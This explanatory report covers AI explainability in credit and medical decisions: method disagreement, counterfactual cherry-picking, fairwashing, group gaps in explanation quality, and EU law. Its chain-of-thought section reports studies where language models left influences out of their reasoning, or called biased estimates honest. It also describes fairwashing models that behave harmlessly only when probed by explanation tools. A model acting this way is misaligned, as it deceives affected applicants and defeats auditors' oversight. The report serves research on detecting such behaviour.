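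Explanations also depend on which type of model the developer trained. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models of different types on 20 datasets. When two models made the same prediction, at least one of their three most important features differed in 76.8% of cases, and all three differed in 8.0%. In census data, sex was sometimes among the top three for a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) but not for a model built from decision trees. An auditor relying on these explanations would investigate one model for sex discrimination and pass the other, although both made the same prediction about the same person.

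Like sparse autoencoders, SHAP can produce plausible explanations of a model that has learned nothing useful. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained one classifier on breast-cancer data to 96% accuracy and another on the same data with random labels. They found the SHAP explanations of the two classifiers hard to tell apart.

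### When the bank chooses the reason

Disagreement between explanation methods is only a nuisance when everyone involved has the same goal, and it can even help. Ribeiro and colleagues used the explanation method LIME on a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism group. A developer would want to know this, and could try several explanation methods and use whatever each one revealed.

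Bordt and colleagues call such contexts cooperative and contrast them with adversarial ones, such as a refused loan. The applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so the bank has no incentive to reveal a weakness. They argue that an explanation helps someone contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true, and that for a complicated model no single true reason exists, only summaries that depend on the choice of method, settings, model and reference group. They conclude that the bank, which makes all of these choices, can pick a summary that suits it, and that an outsider has no principled ground for calling another one more correct.

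The lender in the example could do this without saying anything false, because either a longer credit history or a higher income would have secured the loan. If short credit histories are common among recent immigrants, citing the short history might prompt questions about discrimination, while citing income would sound like ordinary prudence.

The toy network from the first section refused a woman because she earned too much. "You would have been accepted if you had earned 10,000 euros less" is a true counterfactual that exposes the fault. But the network would also have accepted her with debts of 14,000 euros instead of 20,000, so "You would have been accepted if you had owed 6,000 euros less" is equally true. This second explanation sounds sensible and hides the fault.

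Real applications offer many more options. On German Credit, a standard dataset with 20 features per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another type that had made the same decision.

An auditor who checks only a few decisions may miss a bank that picks convenient counterfactuals. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested this on census data in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. They simulated a provider that claimed to report the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the provider's code. For the first 10 people, every reported explanation had as few changes as the best available one, so nothing looked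 wrong. Among the first 100, eight explanations had more changes than necessary, which exposed the provider. At that rate, a random check of 10 people would miss the cherry-picking about 43% of the time.

Software that searches for counterfactuals often relies on chance, which makes a provider's choices even harder to detect. Hinns and colleagues ran 100 pairs of searches, with and without the ban on sensitive features. The ban removes options, so it should lead to explanations with more changes. But in 25 pairs the restricted search found explanations with fewer changes on average, because the software stops at the first answer that works. A provider can also try many settings and disclose only the last, and inspecting the disclosed code won't reveal the others. Hinns and colleagues therefore prefer requiring fixed procedures and reproducible results to trying to detect manipulation afterwards.

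If a regulator fixed the explanation method, reference group and settings in advance, the bank would have much less control over how its decisions are explained. It would still choose the model, and the fixed method may work poorly for some applicants. But much of the harm comes from letting one side make these choices after seeing the results, so the option of fixing them in advance weakens the conclusion that post-hoc explanations are useless when the parties have opposing interests.

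Bordt and colleagues also argue that checking an explanation requires querying the model, and that anyone who can query the model should test its decisions directly. This argument is harder to answer, at least where regulators are concerned. A regulator who submitted the four versions of the loan application would learn everything in the first table and would not need Shapley values. The applicant can't query the model. A counterfactual at least gives her a definite statement that she can act on and later hold the bank to, provided that the bank hasn't replaced the model.

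### Models built to fool an explanation

A dishonest developer can go beyond selecting explanations and build a model whose explanations are false, a practice known as fairwashing. The best-known attack, which Slack and colleagues published in 2020, exploits the way LIME and SHAP generate variations. Mixing the features of different people produces many artificial applicants who don't resemble anyone real, and the developer trains a detector to recognise them. The model then applies a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a harmless one to artificial applicants. Because the explanation software tests the model mostly on artificial applicants, it reports the harmless rule.

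The attack still works in recent tests. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated it on German Credit and on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The models based their decisions only on a protected characteristic, but the explanations ranked irrelevant features as the most important. The paper's new method for scoring explanations, AXE, rated the correct explanation above the false ones every time. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, also reproduced the COMPAS result and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP were substantially better at revealing the bias.

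These defences respond to known attacks, and theory suggests that no general defence exists. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. It also reports that, under certain mathematical assumptions, detecting fairwashing is computationally intractable in the worst case. All this evidence comes from deliberate demonstrations, so it doesn't show how many companies practise fairwashing. Few would need to, because choosing among true explanations is easier and leaves no hidden detector for an investigator to find.

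### Reasons that a language model writes itself

A bank that uses a language model to assess applications gets reasons in plain sentences, without any extra software. This written reasoning, called the chain of thought, seems to show how the model reached its decision, and researchers often treat it that way. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues used a language model to help classify 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025. About 22% relied on the chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning, as did 14 of the 35 medical papers.

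Barez and colleagues argue that a model's account of how it reached an answer is faithful only if it includes every important cause of the answer and correctly describes how those causes led to it. The account doesn't have to list every internal computation. Models often fail to meet this standard even on trivial questions. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. It did not mention that it had also used a sort of memorised table for sums of roughly that size, which its activations showed.

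For loans, the most direct evidence comes from Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and changed one attribute at a time, such as the applicant's gender or religion. They counted an attribute as an unstated bias if it had a statistically significant effect on the decisions and the models cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

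Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points without disclosing it in their explanations. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but its explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Both explanations sound reasonable, so an applicant who saw only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

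The effects were small, and those for gender and ethnicity all favoured women and minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the direction may partly reflect other details that changed along with the attribute, and that some unstated factors may be legitimate. In a test on a model with planted biases, their method found 85% of the secret ones and raised no false alarms about the openly stated ones.

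Most other measurements use hints. Researchers slip an answer into a multiple-choice question, and if the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In a 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9% for 12 open-weight models. The rates depend partly on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can exaggerate the problem.

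Whether a model's reasoning mentions an influence on its answer depends partly on how much work the model must do to use it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with simple hints and with hints they had to decode. All 11 followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. The share of questions on which they did so without mentioning the hint, after subtracting chance, ranged from 3% for two open-weight models to 38% for GPT-5.5. When hints needed decoding, most models followed them without mention at a rate close to chance. This is encouraging for monitoring, which an earlier section covered, but less so for loan applicants, because a name or a clumsy phrase needs no decoding and can influence a decision without appearing in the reasoning.

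Some chains of thought even deny the influence. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, developed other tests partly because newer models often ignore hints. They asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, the good cause would get the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates went from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while its reasoning repeatedly described the answer as honest. A Qwen model openly wrote that it should aim for the good side.

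Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, on a scale from 0 (the donation has no influence) to 1 (the donation always decides the side). Betley and colleagues caution against ranking developers by these results, because they designed the tests mainly on Claude models. The tests also involve odd requests, not loan decisions. But they show that a statement of impartiality in a chain of thought isn't evidence of impartiality.

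Applicants might not see the chain of thought anyway. By a rough keyword count, the models in Young's study acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found the same gap. When a hint appealed to the user's opinion, DeepSeek-V3.2 left it out of the answer in 80 of 82 cases. A bank that copied the final answer into its letter to an applicant would therefore leave out admissions that its staff could have read in the chain of thought.

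A model's reasoning can match its answer and still leave out the cause of that answer, without stating anything false. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, in models that handle images as well as text. The rates in the reasoning and in the answer differed by an average of only 1.39 percentage points in single exchanges, and by less under repeated pressure. This comparison doesn't show whether the reasoning named the user's pressure as the cause. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations by changing the prompt, found cases where nobody could have predicted the model's action from its chain of thought.

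### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use models that people can read directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The lender in the example could replace its model with a scorecard that gives one point for each problem and refuses anyone with two points. The scorecard would make the same four decisions, and anyone who read it could see that a refused applicant would be accepted after fixing either problem.

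The scorecard loses some information. It gives one point both to people with only a low income, whose risk score is 30, and to people with only a short history, whose score is 20. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would want to tell them apart. That lender could publish the original table of four scores, which is also easy to read. But with 20 yes-or-no inputs, a complete table would have more than a million lines, so a readable model has to leave out most combinations. Whether this reduces accuracy depends on how many of those combinations matter.

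When data comes in columns that already mean something, such as income or blood pressure, a simple model can be nearly as accurate as a complex one. Bordt and colleagues found that a linear model performed about as well as a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on a diabetes dataset, and the two agreed on 94% of predictions. They also had similarly low error rates on breast-cancer measurements. Neither comparison included a neural network, and both datasets are standard test cases, so the results don't prove that simple models are always as accurate. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the American credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression, a linear model, for its credit models and gives interpretability as a reason.

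A short list of rules about pixel values would not work for medical scans, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a tumour can appear anywhere in the picture. Neural networks do well with images and ordinary language because they build their own features from the raw data, but researchers struggle to interpret those features. A hospital could have doctors record measurements from each scan and feed those into a readable model, but it would then depend on the doctors noticing what mattered.

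Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, recommend readable models wherever their performance is good enough, and say that accuracy and interpretability don't necessarily conflict. They also imagine a case where the two do conflict, in which a diagnostic tool is wrong 2% of the time but can't explain itself, and a doctor is wrong 15% of the time but can. They expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool. Among 1,000 patients, the doctor would make 130 more mistakes than the tool, and good explanations would make up for that only if they helped someone catch most of those mistakes in time.

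Readable models also leave the lender some discretion, because it can choose among several that are about equally accurate, and each may give an applicant a different reason. Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on how such models hold up when the two sides have opposed interests. The main safeguard is that a lender that publishes its scorecard has to commit to the rules before it sees an applicant, so it can't pick a convenient reason for each letter afterwards.

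Publishing how its model works can hurt a lender, because applicants can game rules they understand. For example, borrowers can improve the debt ratio in their FICO score by asking for higher credit limits without spending more, but this doesn't make them better able to repay. A lender may therefore have an honest reason to keep its model hard to read, though applicants can't easily tell whether its reason is honest.

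## Which people receive an explanation they can use

A lender that likes readable rules but fears losing accuracy can compromise with a hybrid model, which decides some cases by simple rules and sends the rest to a black box. One such model predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using three rules:

- No earlier crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.
- More than five earlier crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend.
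- One to three earlier crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.

A random forest handles every defendant who matches none of the rules. A 22-year-old can't match any rule, so no defendant of that age gets a readable decision.

### Unequal access to readable rules

*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. A group's interpretability coverage is the share of its members whose cases the rules decide. The interpretability coverage disparity is the highest group coverage minus the lowest. If the rules decide 70 of 100 cases in one group and 45 of 100 in another, the disparity is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. The lender could truthfully report that readable rules decide 57.5% of all cases, but that figure wouldn't reveal the gap. The disparity could exist even if the lender approved both groups at the same rate, because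 it depends only on which part of the model handles each case.

Individuals can also be unlucky. A developer could usually have trained many hybrid models that are about equally accurate but send different people to the black box. If f is the share of those models that give a particular person a readable decision, the arbitrariness of that person's treatment is:

1 − 2 × |f − ½|

When half the models give a person a readable decision, the arbitrariness is 1, the same as if the developer had tossed a coin. When 90% do, it is 0.2. It is zero if every model covers the person with rules, but also if every model sends them to the black box, so a low value doesn't mean that the person is treated well.

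Jabbar Zare and colleagues used four methods to train hybrid models on three datasets, covering criminal defendants, incomes in the US census and employment. For each method and dataset, they trained 1,001 models at each of 10 settings and kept the distinct ones whose accuracy was within about 1% of a reference model's. They then compared coverage, the share of people whose cases the rules decided, by age, gender and race. Coverage differed substantially in nearly every comparison. In several, the disparity approached 1, which means that the rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another. In the data on defendants, one method generally gave African-Americans lower coverage than other racial groups.

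Both problems were worst when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. For the disparity, this is partly arithmetic. If two groups are the same size and the rules decide 90% of cases overall, the gap in coverage can't exceed 20 percentage points, with 100% in one group and 80% in the other. If the rules decide half the cases, it can reach 100 points.

Reducing the gap barely lowered accuracy. Jabbar Zare and colleagues modified two of the methods to reject any set of rules whose disparity exceeded a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.05, the disparity was also smaller on data the models had not seen. When they compared men and women in the data on defendants, accuracy hardly changed even with a limit of 0.01, and the models needed only slightly more rules. In some other settings accuracy fell slightly, and in others it rose slightly. The individual arbitrariness stayed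 about the same.

Developers can therefore often reduce unequal coverage without giving up much, but only if someone checks for it. A regulator could check using a list of which cases went to which part of the model. Every experiment used a random forest as the black box, so the results may not hold for neural networks. Nobody has yet tested whether people covered by the rules understand the decisions about them any better.

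### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

Most systems have no readable part, so people depend on post-hoc explanations. Researchers often measure an explanation's fidelity, or how closely it matches the model, as the share of cases in which its simple stand-in makes the same decision as the model. Average fidelity can hide a large gap between groups. If 80 of 100 applicants are men and 20 are women, and fidelity is 95% for the men and 70% for the women, the average is still 90%.

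Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, were among the first to look for gaps in explanation quality between groups. They applied six explanation methods to small neural networks and logistic regressions, using data on credit, school performance and criminal defendants. Besides fidelity, they measured whether similar people got similar explanations, whether repeated runs agreed and how many features an explanation cited. They found a statistically significant difference between groups in 30 of 162 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold. A difference in the number of features is the least worrying, because a model may really use more information about one group than another.

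The type of model mattered more in another study. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets and explained both with LIME. The table shows by how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average.

| What the model predicts | Groups compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
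|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The data, people and explanation method are the same in both columns, and the researchers had full access to both models, so secrecy and money can't explain the difference. LIME's weighted sums suit a logistic regression much better than a neural network, and the mismatch was greater for some groups than for others. However, the gap stayed below one point on two of the four datasets.

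SHAP, which divides a model's score among its inputs, showed no gap between groups when it used every input. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to fewer inputs. Developers often do this to make explanations shorter and easier to read, but the shorter explanations may serve some groups worse. The worst-served group was not always the minority, so an auditor can't assume which group to check.

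The gaps also depend on the data. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which they grew when the data left out relevant variables, or when the groups differed more in their characteristics or in how those characteristics related to the outcome. These effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. To reduce the gaps, Balagopalan and colleagues gave extra weight to cases that LIME's stand-in had got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets but did not remove them.

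*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of sentences about men and women across five language models, using six explanation methods and seven measures of quality. Of 5,040 test runs, 72.4% showed a statistically significant gender difference, and 54.8% showed a considerable one. Which gender got the better explanations depended more on the model than on the explanation method.

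These percentages probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary uses. In more than half of the runs, the model had to identify the gender in a sentence, so gendered words were bound to affect the explanation. Differences were less common when the task was to predict reoffending, although they still appeared in 63% of runs on two of the standard fidelity measures. Dhaini and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on pairs of sentences that were identical except for gendered words. More than 80% of those runs still showed a difference, so biased training data can't be the only cause. Larger models tended to show fewer differences on some tasks. The largest of the five models had about 355 million weights, roughly one eight-thousandth as many as Moonshot AI's flagship.

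### Unequal advice on how to reverse a decision

Counterfactual explanations may suggest changes that are harder for one group to make than for another. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) generated 3,357 counterfactuals for people whom models had turned down, using four credit datasets and one on income. They measured how far each suggested application was from the original.

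The type of model made no statistically significant difference to the gap between groups, though the result for distance only just missed the usual threshold. None of the three types was a neural network. The software that searched for counterfactuals mattered more. One program finds the most similar person in the training data whom the model accepts and uses that person's features as the applicant's target. If the data contains few accepted people from the applicant's group, even the nearest match may be very different from the applicant, who will then be advised to change more than the model requires. Another program constructs new combinations of features and improves them step by step, so it doesn't need a real match. It left almost no gap between groups in the distance or in the number of changes.

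If this explanation is right, some applicants face a heavier burden because of the advice, not the model. A bank could halve its debt requirement for such an applicant by changing its software, without changing the model's weights. The evidence is limited, though. On one dataset, the comparison rested on 14 refused people in one group and 22 in the other. Cavus and Yardimci also recorded a gap as zero unless it hurt the disadvantaged group, so random variation can look like a disadvantage.

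Making a model's approvals fairer doesn't necessarily make its advice fairer. Giving more weight to under-approved groups during training brought approval rates closer together on most datasets but widened the gap in the effort needed to reverse a refusal. Duplicating or removing training examples near the line between approval and refusal did better on both measures.

Comparing only refused people can also make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose a bank refuses 20 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another, and those refused in each group must pay off an average of 4,000 euros before the bank will accept them. The average burden is the same among refused applicants, but across all applicants it is 800 euros in the first group and 2,000 in the second. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) therefore proposes measuring the burden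 across the whole population, including people who were accepted.

Distance is also a crude measure of effort, because people differ in what they can change. Someone who looks after a sick parent may be unable to work longer hours, even if the required rise in income is small. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) explored this with partly artificial loan data in which each person had different limits. When the study linked these limits to race, they added to an existing gender gap, and non-white women received the most demanding and least plausible advice. The study assumed the link with race to see what would follow, so it doesn't show how common such limits are.

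### What the reader brings

These measures compare an explanation with a model or an application, but none shows whether anyone understands the explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* uses the term "epistemic fairness" for the equal ability of all groups to understand explanations and act on them, and reports that no existing metric measures it.

How well people understand an explanation depends on what kind of knowledge they have as well as how much. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes formal knowledge from study, practical knowledge of tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can be about machine learning, the subject of the decision or the wider social setting. In the loan case, an engineer knows what a SHAP value is and a loan officer knows how borrowers get into trouble. The applicant may know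 neither, but she knows why her credit history is short, and the bank could need that information to correct a mistake.

Researchers often don't say whom an explanation method is for, and Suresh and colleagues argue that such methods tend to be clearest to the people who build them. They also note that many organisations say they want to give users insight into their systems, but only the organisations' own developers use the explanation tools.

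In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations on users. Specialists such as radiologists tended to want detail and to notice inaccuracies that other people missed. Non-specialists often preferred short explanations, and technical ones could confuse them or make them distrust the system. Only 17 of the studies included both technical and non-technical users, so the evidence is better on what each group prefers than on how much more one group benefits than the other.

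In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) tested how four styles of explanation affected more than 160 online workers' judgements of a system's fairness. Some styles were better at exposing a problem with the whole model, and others at exposing unequal treatment in a particular case. The workers' reactions also depended on what they already thought about algorithms and fairness. A bank that always uses one style may therefore leave some applicants unable to spot the problem that affects them.

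Explanation software usually produces charts, which are a basic obstacle for people with sight loss. Of the 79 studies that Peixoto and colleagues reviewed, three discussed accessibility, mostly colour blindness, and only one included participants who reported a visual impairment. The team built a road traffic prediction system that works with screen readers and offers simple and detailed versions of LIME and SHAP explanations. Ten people with sight loss signed up, but only three completed the session.

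All three participants found that the simple versions gave them a better overall understanding, although the detailed ones contained more information. Tables were hard to follow even when the screen reader read the row headings aloud, and one participant still struggled with the detailed SHAP chart after the team had added a written description. The participants preferred paragraphs or short lists. Three people are too few to establish what most blind users need, but their difficulties show that listeners can't always use text that a screen reader can read aloud. This obstacle has little to do with neural networks, since a bank that published a readable scorecard as an image would exclude the same people. A counterfactual in one plain sentence would probably be easier to follow by ear.

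### When understanding turns into misplaced trust

An explanation can leave its reader worse off by making a faulty model more convincing. Balagopalan and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw explanations from a bad model became more likely to trust it, even when it was clearly wrong. In another experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, the explanations people found most useful were also the ones they trusted when they shouldn't have. Asking customers whether they are satisfied with a bank's refusal letters is therefore a poor way to test the letters.

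Expertise in a field may not protect people from misleading explanations. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which Lakkaraju and Bastani showed domain experts misleading explanations and found that hiding the role of race or gender could make a biased model look fair. An experienced loan officer may see that an explanation's reasons are sensible but be unable to tell whether the model used them.

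The effects of unequal explanations are hard to predict. Dai and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the name of the hospital. Its explanations for men reveal the error, so doctors ignore the model and use their own judgement. Its explanations for women point to fever and heart rate instead, so doctors trust the model and make more mistakes when treating women. If the model were sound but its explanations for women made it look unsound, doctors would ignore good advice about women. Women get worse care in both cases, but doctors would need to trust the model less in the first case and more in the second.

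To estimate the effect on decisions, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who saw a prediction of whether each applicant would pass the bar exam, together with an explanation. As the gap in fidelity between explanations for men and women grew, so did the gap in how often the officer decided correctly. For the roughly 60,000 people who apply in the United States each year, the simulation implied more than 200 wrong decisions due solely to unfair explanations, or about one in 300. But the officer's behaviour was based on experiments with a different task, and Balagopalan and colleagues say that studies of real decisions are needed to confirm the result.

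A direct test would give real loan officers or doctors explanations of different quality for different groups and compare their decisions. It would also need to include the models people now use. The neural networks in these comparisons mostly worked on tables of a few dozen columns, and none of the experiments covered a large language model that writes its own explanations. Such a model could adapt its wording to an applicant's education or eyesight, which a chart cannot do, but a more fluent explanation could also be easier to believe when it is wrong.

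## Responsibility and proof when a decision cannot be reconstructed

An applicant who gets an explanation she can't use or doesn't believe can still contest the decision. Someone then has to show how it was made, but the organisation that owes her an answer often lacks the evidence. Jankov and Piernot describe this gap in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis released in November 2026 by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. EU law, they argue, is getting better at settling which organisation bears the legal duty, but it is harder to settle whether anyone can reconstruct the decision.

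### From the bank's letter back to the developer's records

Suppose that in spring the bank from the first section refuses the woman with an income of 30,000 euros, and she complains in autumn. By then the software company has retrained its network, and the weight on neuron B in the final step has changed from −2.0 to −1.4. When the bank runs her application again, the score is 1.8 − 1.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the network approves her, even though the bank has a record of refusing her.

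Jankov and Piernot report that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the settings or the thresholds that shaped a particular result. Several companies may be involved, and each may hold part of the picture. If the bank also has a language model summarise each file, the chain looks roughly like this:

| Link in the chain | Whom it has to inform | What it holds | What it usually lacks |
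|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | The companies that build on its model | The model's weights and version history | The bank's rules and final decision |
| Developer of the scoring network | The bank | The network's weights, training records and updates | What the bank's staff did with the score |
| Bank | The applicant | Her application, its own rules and the outcome | The weights, and often the version that scored her |
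| Applicant | Nobody | The letter and the facts of her own life | Everything else |

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this the problem of many hands. They argue that AI agents widen the information gaps between the companies that train models, those that build systems on them and those that use the systems.

Part of this problem comes mostly from missing records rather than from neural networks. If the software company had kept the nine old weights, and the bank had kept her inputs and its threshold, anyone could replay the refusal exactly. That would show whether the bank applied its own model correctly. An investigator could also change her sex or age, if the model used them, and see whether the outcome changed. But the replay wouldn't explain why neuron B counts against her, so good records alone wouldn't settle a dispute about whether the model is sound.

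### The right to know how a score came about

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people who face a fully automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this required companies to explain individual decisions. Chesterman (2020) reports in *Through A Glass, Darkly* that official guidance leaned towards the narrower reading, under which a company had to describe the consequences of its processing but not explain a particular result.

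The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The agency might meet this requirement by telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, but not by giving her a complex formula she couldn't understand.

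That suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the company some choice among several true ones. But the explanation has to be about the procedure the company actually used. A bank that no longer knows which version of a model scored an applicant will struggle to give one.

The agency had also invoked trade secrets. The Court held that a company can't refuse outright on that ground and must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. To do this, the authority needs staff who can understand the information.

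A company may still avoid the duty if a person makes the decision. Chesterman explains that token human involvement doesn't count, and that a reviewer needs the authority, competence and data to reach a different conclusion. The Court had already narrowed this exception in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The agency then has to explain the score, even though the lender sent the rejection.

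The European Commission has proposed narrowing these rights. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, the proposal would let people use their right of access only for data protection purposes and would make automated decisions easier. An applicant who wanted her data as evidence for a discrimination claim might then have to argue about her motives first. Access matters for such claims because people often need an explanation before they can sue or seek compensation, as Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) notes in a manual for businesses.

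### What the AI Act adds, and from when

The EU's AI Act regulates what it calls high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles concern explanation and oversight.

| Article | What it requires | Who owes it to whom | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | A system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, with instructions | Developer to deployer | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
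| 14 | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Developer to deployer | The same dates |
| 86 | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer to the person affected | 2 August 2026, on the face of the text |

The high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance. When the Commission first proposed the delay, a campaigner at Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that someone could be denied a loan because of a biased model without knowing it.

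Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, among the remedies, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows. The postponement doesn't mention it, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general start date stayed at 2 August 2026. So the right to an explanation appears to be in force already.

Article 86 may apply to almost nothing, however. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if a high-risk system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every credit model now in use from the Act, including Article 86. The rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply yet either. A court might read the provisions more generously, but a bank could reasonably argue that it owes no explanation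 under the Act before December 2027, and perhaps none for years afterwards if it keeps its old model unchanged. Much will depend on whether retraining a network counts as a significant change in its design.

Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for this duty. Until the duty applies, someone may have to ask for an explanation of a system without knowing that it exists.

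As worded, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* will require the bank to provide the explanation once all the rules apply, so the bank will need information from its suppliers. The amended Article 25 requires a company that sells a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its models and components on what information and technical access they will provide, and regulators can fine them for failing to do so. Companies whose systems others turn into high-risk ones have a related duty, but it doesn't apply if they clearly specified that nobody should make that change. A developer could therefore avoid that duty with a sentence in its terms, and a customer who ignored the sentence would have to explain the system without the developer's help.

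*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for explanations under Article 86 to be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 requires less. A bank could comply by describing the role of its scoring network and listing income and debt as the main elements of the decision, without mentioning that the woman earned too much.

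### Proving that a system caused an injury

People who suffer physical harm usually want compensation, and to get it they have to prove what went wrong. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" to mean that nobody has clearly assigned the work of checking, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system, or that nobody does it. The law may still apply to such a system. One of Agyei's four cases is the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

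Hundreds of American hospitals used the model before anyone independent had evaluated it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers then checked it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. About 66 of every 1,000 stays would involve sepsis, and the model would catch 22 of those cases, miss 44 and raise about 159 false alarms. Doctors hadn't noticed because they see alerts one patient at a time and can mistake a missed case for bad luck.

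Part of the explanation is that the model had learned to detect doctors' suspicion of sepsis, which is of little use as an early warning. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's performance fell sharply when researchers used only data from before doctors suspected sepsis.

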